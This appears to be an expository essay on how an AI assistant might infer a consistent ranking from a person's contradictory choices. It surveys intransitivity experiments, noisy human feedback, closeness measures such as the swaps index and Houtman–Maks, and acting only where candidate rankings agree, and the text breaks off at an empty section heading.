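# How an AI system should choose when a person's inconsistent preferences fit several consistent rankings equally well

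## How one person's contradictory choices can fit several consistent rankings equally well

An AI system that books trips or drafts letters for someone needs some account of what that person wants. Usually it observes many of the person's choices between options and looks for a consistent set of preferences that would explain them. But people's choices often contradict one another, and then several consistent sets of preferences may explain them equally well. Economists, voting theorists and moral philosophers have worked out rules for acting in this situation, mostly with other problems in mind, and the rules conflict.

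The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preference as central to moral philosophy, decision theory and economics. Someone who prefers A to B rates A above B. A ranking puts all the options in order from best to worst. A utility function gives better options higher numbers, so it can also show how much better one option is than the next. Every utility function yields a ranking, but many utility functions yield the same one. For example, the numbers 1, 0.7 and 0 for A, B and C give the order ABC, and so do 1, 0.1 and 0. They differ on whether B is nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C, which matters a great deal when B is a possible compromise.

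### Cycles and gaps

A person's preferences fit into a ranking only if they are transitive and complete. Transitivity means that if the person prefers x to y and y to z, they also prefer x to z. Completeness means that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

Preferences that break transitivity can form a cycle, a set of preferences that runs in a circle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. No utility function can reproduce a cycle, since it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), and no number is greater than itself. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, put the stakes high for this reason: give up transitivity and the very idea of utility is in trouble, along with nearly every theory that relies on it. (A cycle may also cost its owner money, if a trader leads her round it for a small fee at each step.)

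A person's preferences are incomplete when they contain a gap, which is a pair of options between which the person has shown neither a preference nor indifference. Gaps are easy to confuse with indifference. Suppose someone cannot decide between two careers, and still cannot decide when one of them offers an extra hundred pounds a year. She is not indifferent, because if she were, the extra money would make her prefer the career that offered it. Many gaps exist simply because nobody has asked the person, or because she has had no reason to decide. Completeness is a convenient assumption in economics, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in everyday cases often neither have complete preferences nor need them. For example, a customer who knows which of five coats she wants doesn't need to rank the other four.

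A completion is a complete ranking that keeps every preference a person has and fills the gaps. For example, someone who prefers A to B and A to C, but has shown nothing about B against C, has two completions, ABC and ACB (leaving aside rankings that contain ties). Both agree with all her choices. A cycle can't be removed without overruling some preferences, so a repair is a consistent ranking obtained by reversing some of them to break the cycle. There may be more than one completion or repair. A candidate is a consistent ranking or utility function that fits the person's observed choices as well as any other does.

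### Why three rankings tie

A person's preferences form a cycle when they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If we know nothing else, we can check each of the six strict rankings of the three options against the three observed preferences.

| Ranking, best to worst | Observed preferences it reverses | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | C over A | 1 |
| BCA | A over B | 1 |
| CAB | B over C | 1 |
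| ACB | B over C; C over A | 2 |
| BAC | A over B; C over A | 2 |
| CBA | A over B; B over C | 2 |

No ranking fits all three preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A). ABC, BCA and CAB each contradict one of them, while the other three rankings each contradict two. So three rankings tie for the best fit, and each option comes first in one of them and last in another.

Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, this cycle stays the same, but the ranking ABC becomes BCA, and a second renaming turns it into CAB. Any scoring method that uses only the three observed preferences, and not the names of the options, must therefore give these three rankings the same score. Breaking the tie requires more information, such as how strongly the person holds each preference.

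An even simpler tie needs only two options. If someone picks A over B on Monday and B over A on Thursday, the rankings AB and BA each contradict one of her two choices. Such contradictions are very common in the data people give AI developers.

### An example with four options

Some of the rules need utilities as well as rankings, and three options leave no room for a compromise, so the following example adds utilities and a safe option S. The person's observed choices form a cycle of A over B, B over C, and C over A. Three consistent rankings of A, B and C fit these choices equally well.

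| Option | u1 | u2 | u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| S | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The example stipulates the numbers, which are neither measured nor implied by the observed choices. Without S, u1 gives the order ABC, u2 gives BCA and u3 gives CAB, which are the three repairs of the bare cycle. The person has never compared S with anything, so her choices would allow S in any of four positions in each repair, making twelve possible rankings. The example assumes that other information has ruled out all but the three in which S comes third.

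The middle values also differ on purpose. Under u1, the second-best option is B, worth 0.7. Under u2, it is C, worth 0.5, which is hardly better than playing safe. Under u3, it is A, worth 0.9, which is almost as good as the best option. These utilities remove the symmetry that makes A, B and C interchangeable in the observed cycle.

### Why an AI system runs into the tie

A person can have cyclic preferences for years without noticing, but an assistant that has to book one of A, B, C or S for her by this evening must decide what to do. Even waiting has consequences, since the offer may lapse.

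The usual training methods make matters worse by assuming that a person has a single objective. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces this assumption through several methods. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behavior to infer the reward they seem to pursue. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and a second model learns to score answers as they would. Both methods assume that one utility or reward function describes the person well, apart from noise. The standard model of this noise makes the probability of a choice proportional to the exponential of its expected utility, so people choose the better option more often, especially when the difference is large.

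For pairs of options this gives the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of picking x over y depends only on u(x) − u(y). Suppose the model is fitted to the cycle alone, with one observation for each preference. The three differences u(A) − u(B), u(B) − u(C) and u(C) − u(A) always add up to zero, and the best fit sets all of them to zero. The fitted model therefore rates A, B and C as equally good, although the person expressed a preference every time. If one of the three questions is then repeated and she gives the same answer, the winner of that pair gets the highest fitted score, so the option the system favours depends on which question happened to be asked twice.

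*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of models for scoring answers, acknowledges that human preferences are often intransitive but fits a transitive Bradley–Terry model anyway, as a smooth approximation of the messier data. When the raw labels form a cycle that contradicts a trusted reference model, the procedure corrects the conflicting labels or gives them less weight. The reference model therefore determines which of the possible repairs is used.

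Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that we cannot determine a person's preferences from her behaviour, even with a rule that favours simple explanations. The data cannot rule out that she systematically acts against her own preferences. The three-way tie is a milder problem, but it is harder to dismiss because it remains even if we grant that people mostly choose what they prefer.

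### Do people really choose in circles?

In a classic 1969 experiment, the psychologist Amos Tversky offered students five gambles, each with a prize and a chance of winning it. The chance rose slightly from one gamble to the next, from 7/24 for the first to 11/24 for the last, while the prize fell. Tversky suspected that people would ignore a small difference in the chances and choose the bigger prize, but would choose the better chance when the difference was large. Someone who follows this rule prefers the first gamble to the second, the second to the third, and so on, but prefers the last gamble to the first.

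*Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2020) reports that Tversky gave eighteen students a preliminary test and kept the eight whose answers already leaned towards the predicted pattern. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose twenty times between the two gambles in each of the ten pairs. People do not choose the same way every time, so Tversky counted x as preferred to y if the student picked x in at least half of the trials, and then tested whether these preferences were transitive. He found a statistically significant violation for five of the eight.

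The finding became famous, but the statistics behind it turned out to be faulty. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne redid the analysis with a corrected test and found a significant violation in only one of the eight students. Regenwetter and colleagues then challenged the majority criterion itself, using the example of an adviser who lets a student choose between two meeting places at a time. She picks the alumni centre (A) over the library (B), the library over the coffee shop (C), and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each in 20 cases out of 30. Her majority choices form a cycle even though she always follows the same rule, which is to pick the place closer to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, so her rankings on the three days are ABC, BCA and CAB.

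So a person may have a consistent ranking at every moment and still produce a cycle in the totals. Regenwetter and colleagues propose a test that allows for this. If someone always has a transitive ranking, even one that changes from moment to moment, then for any three options x, y and z the choice probabilities must satisfy P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1. The adviser just passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A second adviser in the story, who picks A over B and B over C in 90 per cent of cases and A over C in 70 per cent, fails with 1.1, although his majority choices are transitive. One of Tversky's eight students clearly failed this test, and another was on the borderline. Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. In the 54 resulting data sets they found two significant violations, both from the same student,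 which is about as many as chance alone would produce.

They also object that Tversky's students had to choose one gamble from each pair and could not express indifference or decline to compare. A gap in a student's preferences therefore looked like any other choice. Someone with no view picks each gamble about half the time, and spurious majority cycles arise most easily when choice probabilities are near one half.

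Later work partly supports Tversky. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) collects the Bayesian reanalyses, which compare how well transitive and unrestricted models account for the data. In the replications of Tversky's study, the choices of over a fifth of participants are strong evidence against majority transitivity, and those of about a quarter are strong evidence against the inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues proposed.

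One way to separate real cycles from noise uses the time people take to decide. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) relies on the well-confirmed findings that people decide more slowly and make more errors when two options are close in value. Choices that go against a person's real preference should therefore tend to be slow. If, for every possible deadline, a person chose x more often than y in the decisions made before it, then they prefer x to y under a very broad class of assumptions about noise. The paper applies this method to two existing experiments, with 60 and 30 participants. Among the closed chains of options for which the method could settle every link, an average of 19 per cent in one experiment and 14 per cent in the other formed genuine cycles. The method could settle every link in only 21 per cent of chains in the first experiment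 and 54 per cent in the second, so most chains in the first experiment remain undecided.

It seems that some people have cyclic preferences over some options, but that most people most of the time do not. The rates of cycles in these experiments do not carry over to ordinary life, because the experimenters picked gambles that were likely to produce cycles. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2016) built lotteries around a paradox of probability, and with these lotteries a cycle could be the most common pattern.

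But this dispute matters less for an AI system than one might expect. Regenwetter and colleagues explain the adviser's cycle by saying that she switches between ABC, BCA and CAB, the same three rankings that fit the bare cycle equally well. An assistant that knew only her totals and had to book one room for the whole term would face the three-way tie whether or not she had ever been inconsistent.

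Instability is better documented than cycles, and closer to the data AI systems learn from. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which came back twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the considerations for each patient were evenly balanced. When the researchers trained models on the answers using one standard method, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable.

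Ratings of AI answers show the same weakness. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier verdicts. They were so inconsistent on pairs where they had first called one answer only slightly better that the researchers left those judgements out when they tested their models. That is sensible for a clean test, but an assistant in use has to decide close calls too.

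### Three readings of a tie

How the system should handle a tie depends partly on what caused it, and choices alone may not reveal the cause. Keswani and colleagues found that many of their steadier participants relied on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case their earlier answers deserve more trust, or gradually forming a view, which would favor the later ones. The researchers could not tell from the answers which explanation was correct.

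On one view, a single candidate ranking is the person's true preference, and the others fit only because the data are poor. Engineers often start from this view. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), which deals with conflicting labels from several annotators, explicitly assumes that "a latent true preference exists" and tries to infer it while estimating how reliable each annotator is. The adviser's case is a variant in which her true ranking depends on the day, so anyone who learns the day learns the ranking. This view supports looking for a finer test that picks out the right candidate or, failing that, averaging over the candidates, weighted by their probability.

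Alternatively, there may be no fact about which candidate ranking is right. The person has three preferences that do not fit into one ranking, and nothing else about her, even if fully known, favours one way of repairing them over another. The symmetry of a bare cycle makes this plausible, as do some gaps in a person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a single utility function cannot represent values that a person does not measure on a common scale. Someone torn between a career abroad and living near her parents may have no exchange rate between the two to report. This reading favours acting only where all the candidates agree, or else giving them equal weight and choosing by a vote, by a points system such as the Borda rule, or by guarding against the worst case.

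The remaining possibility is that the person forms the preference only when asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) offers some evidence for this. One annotator rated the same neutral AI answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Of 44 such inconsistencies, the study classifies 25 as probably non-attitudes, where the rater had no real view, and 14 as preferences that the rater probably constructed on the spot. Only one looked like a genuine preference that had not yet settled. This classification is a matter of judgement, and other people might classify some cases differently, but they would have to change a great many before most looked like imperfect measurements of a fixed ranking. This reading favours asking the person, although the wording and timing of the question would then help shape the answer.

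## Picking the single closest ranking

The obvious response to a tie is to look for a better measure of fit. ABC, BCA and CAB tie when we only count how many of the person's preferences each ranking reverses. That count ignores how often the person expressed each preference and what else was on offer at the time. Someone who takes this view expects a better measure to leave one ranking, which the assistant can then treat as what the person wants. Most software that learns preferences could then keep its single utility function.

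A bare cycle is symmetric, so a better measure of closeness can help only when the data contain more than the cycle, such as repeated choices, choices from larger menus, or gaps.

### Three measures of closeness

The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell measured the distance between two sets of preferences by their pairwise disagreements. Nishimura and Ok (2023) state a general version in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*. Each set of preferences is written as a list of pairs ("A over B", "B over C" and so on), and the distance is the number of pairs that appear on only one of the two lists. The rankings ABC and BAC disagree only about A and B, so the distance between them is 2, counting "A over B" from one list and "B over A" from the other. Between two strict rankings, the distance is always twice the number of reversed pairs.

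Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, start from choices instead. Suppose a ranking is right and the person still chose something other than the best option on the menu. Then she must have passed over every option that ranks above the one she took. Their swaps index counts these options for each observed choice, multiplies the count by the share of the data which that choice makes up, and adds up the results:

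swaps(P) = Σ f(M, a) × (number of options in M that P ranks above a)

Here P is the ranking, M is a menu, a is the option chosen from it, and f(M, a) is the relative frequency of that observation. The closest ranking is the one with the lowest total.

When a menu has only two options, at most one can rank above the chosen one, so the swaps index just counts reversals and the cycle's best-fitting rankings stay tied. Choices from larger menus give more information, for example when the person with the cycle is offered A, B and C together and takes A.

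| Ranking | Swaps in the three pairs | Swaps when she took A from all three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CAB | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ACB | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| BCA | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| BAC | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| CBA | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Each of the four observations has a frequency of 1/4, so ABC has an index of 1/4 and is the only closest ranking. If she had taken B, it would have been BCA, and if she had taken C, CAB. In the four-option example, this one extra choice would leave u1 as the only candidate, and the assistant would book A, although A is worth 0 under u2. (The index yields only the order ABC. The numbers in u1 have to come from somewhere else.)

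Nishimura and Ok's top-difference measure compares how two people with different preferences would choose. For each possible menu, there is one list per person of the options that nothing else on the menu beats under that person's preferences. The measure is the number of options that appear on only one of the two lists, added up over all menus.

The rankings ABC and BAC disagree about the top two places. People with these rankings make different choices from the menus {A, B} and {A, B, C}. Each difference contributes 2, so the distance is 4. ABC and ACB disagree about the bottom two places, which changes the choice only from {B, C}, so the distance is 2. Counting pairwise reversals gives 2 in both cases. The contrast grows with the number of options. With five, reversing the top two gives a distance of 16, while reversing the bottom two still gives 2. This seems right for an assistant, which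 will rarely find that only someone's two least favourite hotels are available.

Nishimura and Ok define the measure only for transitive preferences. If we apply the same count to the bare cycle, all three repairs are at distance 3 from it, so they tie again.

### An option she has never compared with anything

The measures differ much more in how they treat gaps. Nishimura and Ok note that under pairwise reversals, every strict completion of a person's incomplete preferences is equally close to them, and no complete ranking is closer. (A strict completion fills every gap with a preference, never with indifference.) They leave the proof to the reader. A complete ranking must fill every gap, which adds at least one pair per gap, and a strict completion adds exactly one.

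This makes the measure useless for an option the person has never compared with anything. Suppose she ranks three options ABC and has never compared S with any of them. Then S can come first, second, third or last, and all four rankings are at distance 3, so the measure doesn't help the assistant decide whether to book S.

The top-difference measure gives a single closest complete ranking here, with S and A sharing first place. The four strict completions are all at distance 7. Putting S level with C reduces the distance to 6, level with B to 5, and level with A to 3.

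But this answer arises because she has never compared S with anything. Nothing beats S on any menu, so S counts as a possible choice from every menu that includes it. The completion that comes closest to reproducing these choices puts S at the top, which makes an option the assistant knows nothing about rank as high as her favourite. This may fairly describe what an undecided person could end up choosing, and Nishimura and Ok have sharper predictions about indecisive people in mind as one use. But it is no evidence that S would be good for her, so anyone who wants to act on the answer should be wary. In the four-option example, where other information about S is available, S comes third under every candidate.

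The measure can also leave more than one ranking. In another of Nishimura and Ok's examples, the person prefers A to B and A to C, and has not compared S with anything. Two completions are at distance 4, and no complete ranking is closer. One puts S level with A at the top, and the other puts S level with B and C at the bottom.

In the same example, even a unique closest ranking can change with the number of options worse than A, although that number is no evidence about where S belongs. If A beats k other options and she has compared S with none of them, putting S at the top gives a distance of k × 2^(k−1), and putting it at the bottom gives 2^k. With one inferior option the distances are 1 and 2, so the closest ranking puts S at the top. With two they are equal. With three they are 12 and 8, so the closest ranking puts S at the bottom.

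Nishimura and Ok also show that any number of rankings can tie for closest. In their example of ten options, one favourite is above two equally good options, which are above six equally good ones. The tenth option is not comparable with any of the others, and placing it level with any of the three groups gives a ranking equally close to the original preferences. Adding more groups of suitable sizes gives more ties.

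The measure does have one property an assistant would want. Nishimura and Ok prove that the closest complete ranking always keeps every preference the person has expressed, so the assistant can use it to fill gaps without overruling her.

### How rare are exact ties?

A defender of picking the single closest ranking can accept all of this and reply that exact ties almost never happen. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that, for the swaps index, the data sets with more than one closest ranking have measure zero.

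We can represent a data set as a list of frequencies, one for each combination of a menu and a choice, which add up to 1. Two rankings tie when these frequencies satisfy a particular linear equation. The lists that satisfy it form a flat slice through the space of all possible lists, and the slice has no volume. There are only finitely many pairs of rankings, so all the slices together have no volume either. If we drew the frequencies at random from a continuous distribution, the chance of an exact tie would be zero.

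They also show that the closest ranking is often the right one. Suppose the person has a true ranking but makes mistakes, and that for any two options, she chooses the better one more often than the worse, counting all menus that contain both. Then no ranking has a lower total than her true ranking, and if the data cover every menu, no other ranking does as well.

The proof starts with any ranking other than her true one, which must have two neighbouring options in the wrong order. Exchanging them changes the count only for menus where both were available and she chose one of them. Since she chooses the better one more often, the exchange cannot raise the count. Repeating this step eventually produces her true ranking. The condition that she chooses the better option more often holds in several standard models of error, including random noise in how she values the options and occasional slips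 when choosing. So if there is one true ranking behind the data, there is a good case that the swaps index will find it.

There is also experimental support. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) recruited 282 people for two versions of an experiment with six options, each a pair of £10 gift cards. Participants saw 50 menus of two to four options and could choose more than one option from a menu. In one version they could also postpone the choice at a small cost. One of three models of choice explained 56 per cent of participants well, and a single preference relation fitted best for 86 per cent of these. That share is high, but it amounts to slightly less than half of all participants.

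A single preference relation may also rank some options equally. In the version without postponement, 100 of the 138 participants in the analysis came close to maximising some utility function, and for 83 per cent of them the best-fitting preferences included at least one indifference. A tie does no harm if the person really is indifferent, since either option will do.

The larger problem is that few assistants have fifty choices from the same six options to work with. Apesteguia and Ballester acknowledge that the measure-zero result fails when there is only one observation per menu, but add that ties become rare as the number of options grows. With three options, ties are common. There are three menus of two options and one menu of three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible records with one choice from each menu, and 12 of them leave a tie under the swaps index.

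For example, someone might choose A over B, B over C and A over C, but choose B when offered all three. The rankings ABC and BAC then tie, because each needs one swap. All twelve ties occur when the choices from pairs are consistent with each other. When those choices form a cycle, the choice from all three always breaks the tie. If all 24 possible records were equally likely, ties would come up half the time. Real people are less erratic than that, so ties would be less common. Still, an assistant that has watched someone make four choices can hardly rely on a theorem about continuous frequencies.

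Near-ties are more troublesome than exact ties, because more data does not remove them if the person's underlying frequencies are close. Suppose the assistant has seen 100 choices for each pair, and the person took A over B 61 times, B over C 60 times and C over A 59 times. The ranking ABC contradicts 138 of the 300 choices, CAB 140 and BCA 142. ABC is the single closest ranking, so the assistant books A. If the person had taken C over A 61 times instead of 59, CAB would have been closest and the assistant would have booked C. Those two choices are less than 1 per cent of the data, and the people in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study changed their answers far more often than that.

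The assistant has to book something, and even a slightly better fit is a reason to choose ABC, but the size of the lead also matters. Suppose she has one true ranking, all six rankings were equally likely at the start, and each of her choices has an independent 40 per cent chance of being an error. ABC contradicts two fewer of her choices than CAB does, which makes it only (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 times as likely. The probability of ABC is about 61 per cent, so an assistant that acts on ABC alone ignores a 39 per cent chance that another ranking is correct. In the four-option example, those other rankings include one under which A is worth nothing.

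### The winner depends on the measure

Even when each measure yields a single ranking, different measures may yield different ones. Economists have long used a measure by Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks that is simpler than the swaps index. It counts how many observations we would have to discard before the rest fit a ranking, so it treats every mistake as equally bad.

Suppose a person always takes A when offered A and either B or C. When offered only B and C, she takes C three times and B twice. When offered all three, she takes A four times and B twice.

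| Ranking | Observations to discard | Swaps |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 5 | 5 |
| ACB | 4 | 6 |

The other four rankings do worse on both counts. A comes first in both remaining rankings, so the assistant books A if it is available. If A sells out, the assistant should book B according to the swaps index and C according to Houtman and Maks.

The two measures differ on the two occasions when she took B from all three options. If her ranking is ACB, she passed over both A and C each time. Houtman and Maks count each occasion as one mistake, and the swaps index counts it as two. Apesteguia and Ballester derive the swaps index from seven axioms, and the Houtman–Maks measure satisfies all but one, which allows us to break down a mistake on a large menu into separate mistakes on smaller ones. They defend this axiom by arguing that economists base their idea of welfare on comparisons between pairs,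 so a measure of lost welfare should do the same. This is a reasonable argument about what a good measure should be like, but we can't learn from her choices whether passing over two better options is twice as bad as passing over one.

They also describe a more general index that lets an analyst give each pair of options its own weight, for instance because some mistakes are known to be more serious than others. Such weights could break the tie even in the bare cycle. If overruling "C over A" counts for less than overruling either of the other two preferences, ABC is the closest ranking. But if nothing about the person supports the weights, whoever set them has chosen the ranking for her.

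When the options are quantities instead of a short list, there may be no closest ranking. In *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024) study shoppers who buy amounts of several goods at given prices. They consider all continuous utility functions that rise when the shopper gets more. They show that a best-fitting function need not exist under four standard measures of misfit, including a continuous version of the swaps index, but that one always exists under the Houtman–Maks measure.

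One of their examples shows why. At prices of 2 and 1, a shopper spends 12 on four units of each good, written (4, 4). She could have bought (2, 5) for 9 and spent the remaining 3 on more of either good, so she must strictly prefer (4, 4) to (2, 5). At prices of 1 and 2, she spends 12 on (2, 5). (4, 4) would also have cost 12, so (2, 5) must be at least as good, which contradicts the preference implied by her first purchase.

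Now suppose that in the first purchase she had swapped a tiny amount of the first good for twice that amount of the second, which costs the same. At the second set of prices, this new bundle costs slightly more than 12, so she could not have afforded it when she bought (2, 5), and the contradiction disappears. The swap can be as small as we like, so we can find utility functions whose misfit is as close to zero as we like. But no utility function has a misfit of exactly zero, so none fits best.

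This result matters to an assistant that divides up a grocery budget, but not to one that picks from a list of four trips, because four trips have only finitely many rankings and one of them must have the lowest score. An analyst can also get round the problem by restricting the search to a suitable family of utility functions, or by relying only on the comparisons that all sufficiently good fits share, as Chen and colleagues propose. Lu and Netzer (2023) show in *The Swaps Index for Consumer Choice* that a closest preference does exist, and that the true preference is among the closest, when the shopper is more likely, in a precise sense, to choose better bundles. They also find that some models of limited attention break this condition.

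### When the mistakes are unknown too

All these measures assume that the person tries to choose the best option on the menu and sometimes fails. Psychologists and economists have described other ways of choosing, under which the same choices may imply quite different rankings.

*Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) considers the same four choices that broke the tie above: A over B, B over C, C over A, and A when all three are available. It lists every way each of three models can explain these choices exactly.

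- Under shortlisting, the person first eliminates options by one criterion and then chooses among the rest by another. For instance, she drops C whenever B is there, and otherwise prefers C to A and A to B.
- Under limited attention, she has one ranking but does not notice every option. Taking away an option she had not noticed does not change which options she notices.
- Under overwhelming choice, she also has one ranking and may miss options, but anything she notices on a large menu she also notices on a smaller one.

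There are 12 explanations under shortlisting, 11 under limited attention and 6 under overwhelming choice. Each shortlisting explanation involves two criteria, so it doesn't give her a single ranking. Explanations under the other two models do, and they divide up as follows.

| Ranking | Explanations under limited attention | Explanations under overwhelming choice |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 6 | 0 |
| ACB | 3 | 0 |
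| CAB | 2 | 3 |
| BCA | 0 | 2 |
| CBA | 0 | 1 |
| BAC | 0 | 0 |

Only BAC is ruled out altogether. Under overwhelming choice, A is never her favourite, even though she chose it from the full menu of three. She must have noticed A there to choose it, so she must also have noticed it when only A and C were on offer. She took C that time, so she prefers C to A. On this account, she took A from the larger menu because she overlooked C. The swaps index instead ranks A above C and treats her choice of C over A as the mistake.

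Akgün and Gerasimou try to narrow down the explanations by favouring those closer to ordinary rational choice. For shortlisting, they drop an explanation if another one includes all its comparisons under both criteria and adds more. For the two attention models, they drop an explanation if there is another with the same ranking in which the person notices more. In the example, this leaves three explanations under each attention model.

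But the filter leaves exactly one explanation for each ranking in the table, because it only compares explanations that share a ranking. It can discard accounts of what she noticed without ever eliminating a ranking, so it doesn't help an assistant determine whether she prefers A to C.

They then apply the models to two experiments that the economist Paola Manzini ran with members of Ravelry, a social network for knitters. In one, 277 people chose from all 11 menus that four knitted dresses can form. In the other, 336 people chose from 16 menus of five ponchos. A strict ranking perfectly explained the choices of 195 people in the first experiment and 169 in the second. The table covers the remaining 82 and 167 people. Its last row gives the number of rankings that are closest by the Houtman–Maks measure, with no filtering.

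| Model | Dresses: people it fits exactly | Dresses: average explanations before filtering | Dresses: after filtering | Ponchos: people it fits exactly | Ponchos: average after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting, transitive criteria | 5% | 24 | 4 | 9% | 32 |
| Shortlisting, any criteria | 5% | 768 | 32 | 10% | 640 |
| Limited attention | 91.5% | 1,932 | 8 | 100% | 79 |
| Overwhelming choice | 62% | 664 | 11 | 62% | 53 |
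| Closest ranking, allowing mistakes | – | – | 1.5 | – | 1.6 |

For one person in the poncho experiment, there were nearly 351,000 explanations under limited attention before filtering.

These figures give some support to choosing the closest ranking. The median inconsistent knitter had one closest ranking in both experiments, although averages of about 1.5 mean that a fair number of people had two or more. Limited attention fits so many people partly because it can fit almost anything. In the poncho experiment, it also fitted all 10,000 simulated people who chose at random. Akgün and Gerasimou checked which fits were better than random choosers would be likely to achieve. Of the closest-ranking fits, 68 per cent passed for the dresses and 80 per cent for the ponchos, while none of the fits under the two attention models passed.

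A model that can fit any set of choices gains no support from fitting these knitters' choices. The knitters may still have missed some dresses, since people plainly do overlook options, especially on long lists. The closest ranking is unique mainly because the method defines in advance what counts as a mistake.

### Can simplicity settle it?

Armstrong and Mindermann's result, discussed earlier, is an argument against choosing the simplest overall explanation of a person's behaviour, covering both what she wants and how she goes wrong. They divide an account of a person into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which describes how she turns her wants into actions, including her errors. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. For example, someone who ranks the options ABC and always takes the best one behaves exactly like someone who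 ranks them CBA and always takes the worst.

Suppose we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both parts. Any such program also generates her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. But three absurd accounts come very close to this minimum. In one, she wants nothing and just acts as she does. In another, she wants to do what she does at every moment, and is perfectly rational. In the third, she wants the opposite and always does what she wants least. The program for each account needs only a description of her behaviour and a few standard lines of code.

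The account we would believe may be that she likes quiet hotels and books carelessly when she is tired. That account has to generate the same behaviour as the absurd ones and also separate the liking from the carelessness, so it can't be much shorter than they are and may well be longer. A preference for short programs therefore doesn't ensure that we find it.

One weakness in the argument is the phrase "much shorter". The mathematics shows only that the absurd accounts are within a fixed number of bits of the simplest one, and this number depends on the programming language. If each extra bit halves an account's initial probability, an account that is twenty bits shorter starts out about a million times more probable. So the sensible account could still win, although the argument does show that this isn't guaranteed.

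The argument may also seem to prove too much, because it would apply equally to physics, where a preference for simple theories works well enough. Physicists divide what they observe into laws and starting conditions, and they too could choose an absurd division, with no laws and a complete list of events. But two divisions that yield the same events also yield the same predictions, so a physicist can often ignore the difference. The difference matters to an assistant because it has to act on the reward function alone. If it adopts the perverse account, it will try to give her what she likes least.

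The more practical reply is to add an assumption about how people err. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that we need one, but argue that it cannot come from the behaviour itself. Apesteguia and Ballester assume that a person chooses the better of two options more often than the worse, which rules out someone who always chooses the worst. This assumption is hard to dispute when there are only two options to compare.

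The condition is less safe to assume for the data an assistant is likely to have. If her favourite hotel is on the third page of the search results, she will rarely book it, and the condition fails. Apesteguia and Ballester name models in which people consider only some of the options as the main case where their index does not recover the true ranking. A designer who knows what was on the first page can correct for this.

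Evidence other than choices also helps. She may take unusually long over a decision, cancel a booking an hour later, or complain about the hotel when she gets home. Any of these could suggest that a choice was a mistake, if we assume that people hesitate more over mistakes than over good choices and complain more about what they dislike.

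## Acting only where all candidates agree

When no measure of fit singles out one ranking, the assistant can use what the candidate rankings agree on instead of choosing between them. Under this rule, it treats one option as better than another only if every candidate ranks it higher, and it draws no conclusion about a pair of options if any two candidates disagree about them.

Acting only where all candidates agree works well when the person hasn't compared some of the options. If the possible complete rankings are ABC and ACB, both put A first, so the assistant keeps every preference the person has expressed and leaves the order of B and C undecided.

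When her preferences form a cycle, the rule discards all three preferences she expressed, because each of the repairs ABC, BCA and CAB reverses a different one. The safe option S doesn't help in the four-option example, because A is worse than S under u2, B under u3 and C under u1, and the candidates disagree about all six pairs.

### One preference, many utility functions

The mathematics behind the rule comes from work on gaps. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, study preferences over lotteries, which give each possible outcome a known chance. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that if such preferences satisfy a few axioms, including completeness, the person acts as if she were maximising the expected value of a utility function. Dubra and colleagues drop completeness and keep the other axioms. They prove that there is then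 a set of utility functions, U, such that for any lotteries p and q:

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

Here E_p[u] is the expected value of u under lottery p. The set is unique except for changes that don't affect the comparisons. For example, adding the average of u1 and u2 as a fourth candidate changes nothing, because any lottery that does better under both also does better under their average.

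The theorem derives a set of utility functions from an incomplete preference, while an assistant starts with a set of candidate rankings and derives an incomplete preference from them.

A lottery over A, B and C can also be better than S under all three candidates, even though none of the three options is on its own. If the assistant picks one of them at random with equal chances, the expected utility is about 0.57 under u1, 0.5 under u2 and 0.63 under u3, while S is worth 0.4 under each. This result depends on the sizes of the utilities, which can't be inferred from the cycle alone.

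### Criteria for inconsistent choosers

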